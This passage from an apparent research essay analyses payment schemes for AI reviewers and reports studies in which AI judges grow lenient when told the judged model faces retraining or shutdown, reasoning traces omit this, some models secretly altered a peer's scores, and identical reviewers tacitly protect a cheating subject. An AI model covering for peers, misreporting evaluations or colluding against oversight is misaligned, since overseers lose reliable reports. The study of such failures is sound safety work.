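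A penalty for accepting bad work does not easily solve the problem. In a simplified case, suppose an agent earns 1 point for accepting sound work and loses λ points for accepting unsound work. If the work is sound with probability p, accepting it without evidence is profitable unless

λ > p / (1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed 4 points if 80% of the work is correct, and 99 points if 99% is. In the game that *PROVE* analyses, peers' work is correct 87% of the time, and the penalty has to exceed about 11 points. The required penalty grows without limit as agents become more competent. *PROVE* therefore trains agents by rewarding them for obtaining verified evidence rather than for good outcomes. A code reviewer, for example, would be rewarded for running the tests, whether they pass or fail.

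### Leniency without a bribe

A reviewer may be lenient even when nobody pays it to be. *OSReward* (2026) examines models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. These judges wrongly accepted failed attempts about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. Among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the agent claimed success at the end. Their leniency seems to come from credulity rather than loyalty to the agent. Payments can correct it only if the judge can be more accurate by checking more carefully.

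Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether a judge responds to the consequences for the model it is judging. Three models judged whether each of the same 1,520 responses was safe, with only one passage of the instructions changed between conditions. One version mentioned no consequences. The others stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

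The effects were largest for borderline responses, which presented harmful material as harmless information. The table shows how often each judge labelled such responses unsafe on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behaviour.

| Judge | No consequences mentioned | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
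| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

When the instructions mentioned consequences, the share of responses that the judges called unsafe fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over all types of response on two safety benchmarks. On the second benchmark, however, Qwen2.5-72B became slightly stricter about borderline responses, or did not change.

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach more people. They attribute the leniency to conflict avoidance learned in training. Concern for the judged model could also explain it, because a high score benefits that model under all three conditions. But a judge with that concern should respond most strongly to the threat of permanent shutdown, which had slightly less effect on average than the threat of retraining. The experiment shows that consequences for the judged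 model can change a verdict, but it does not establish the reason.

One of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. A keyword search of 4,560 such texts found no mention of the consequences, though it could have missed a subtle reference. A company that relied on reading its reviewers' reasoning would probably have missed the leniency.

The peer-preservation experiments mentioned at the start, in which some models secretly altered a peer's scores, are stronger evidence of protectiveness.

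### Concern for a peer as a cost of reporting

A reviewer's concern for its subject can be added to the payment conditions derived earlier. With a reward r for a confirmed accusation, a deposit d, and a probability a that the company accepts the accusation, a reviewer accused when a·r was greater than (1 − a)·d. Suppose the reviewer also minds the harm to the subject as much as it would mind losing h points. The harm occurs only if the company accepts the accusation, so the condition becomes

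a·(r − h) > (1 − a)·d,

or

a > d / (r − h + d).

Concern therefore has the same effect as a smaller reward. Suppose the reward is 100 and the deposit is 25. A reviewer that saw "bad" then believes the company will accept its accusation with probability 0.68 if subjects cheat 20% of the time, and 0.33 if they cheat 5% of the time.

| Concern for the subject, in points | Chance of acceptance the reviewer needs | Accuses when 20% cheat? | Accuses when 5% cheat? |
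|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 38% | Yes | No |
| 90 | 71% | No | No |

A little concern for the subject changes the reviewer's decision only in doubtful cases, which is consistent with the larger shifts that Gupta and colleagues found on borderline responses. Once the concern exceeds the reward, the reviewer will not accuse even if it is certain of being believed. Concern also reduces the bribe needed to keep the reviewer quiet. When 20% of subjects cheat, a reviewer with no concern for the subject expects to gain about 60 points by accusing. If its concern is 40 points, the expected gain and the necessary bribe both fall to 33.

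The company can compensate by raising the reward, but some agents may lean the other way, like those in the Google DeepMind experiment that raised the alarm about cheating peers without being paid to. An agent that wants to see wrongdoers punished needs less reward to report real misconduct. But if an agent simply wants a particular subject punished, its hostility adds to the reward for a false accusation. If the hostility is worth s points, an accusation against the reviewer's own "good" signal loses points only when

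a·(r + s) < (1 − a)·d,

where a is now the chance that the company accepts an accusation from a reviewer that saw "good". When 5% of subjects cheat, this chance is 0.06. A reward of 100 and a deposit of 25 then keep reviewers honest if their concern is below about 50 points or their hostility is below about 285. With a reward of 200 and the same deposit, the limits are about 150 points of concern and 185 of hostility. Raising the deposit along with the reward widens the range further.

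To set these amounts, the company needs an estimate of h. It could plant cheating in some repairs, give them to reviewers, and vary both the reward and what the reviewers know about the consequences for the subject. If a reviewer reports the cheating when it believes the subject will not be harmed, but stays silent when it expects the subject to be shut down, concern for the subject explains the silence better than carelessness does. The company could also tell reviewers nothing about the consequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest this kind of blind evaluation but have not tested it.

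Concern for the subject is harder to offset when the company relies on peer prediction, because reviewers may share it. Suppose a reviewer treats each accusation as equivalent to losing 10 points, and 5% of subjects cheat. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, a reviewer that hides a "bad" signal loses only 0.34 points on average if its peer is honest, so the company has to multiply the payments by 29 to make honesty worthwhile. If the peer hides half of its "bad" signals, the loss halves and the multiplier rises to 58. If the peer hides all of them, as a copy with the same concern might, no multiplier is large enough, and the reviewers behave as if they had agreed to protect the subject, even though they never communicated.
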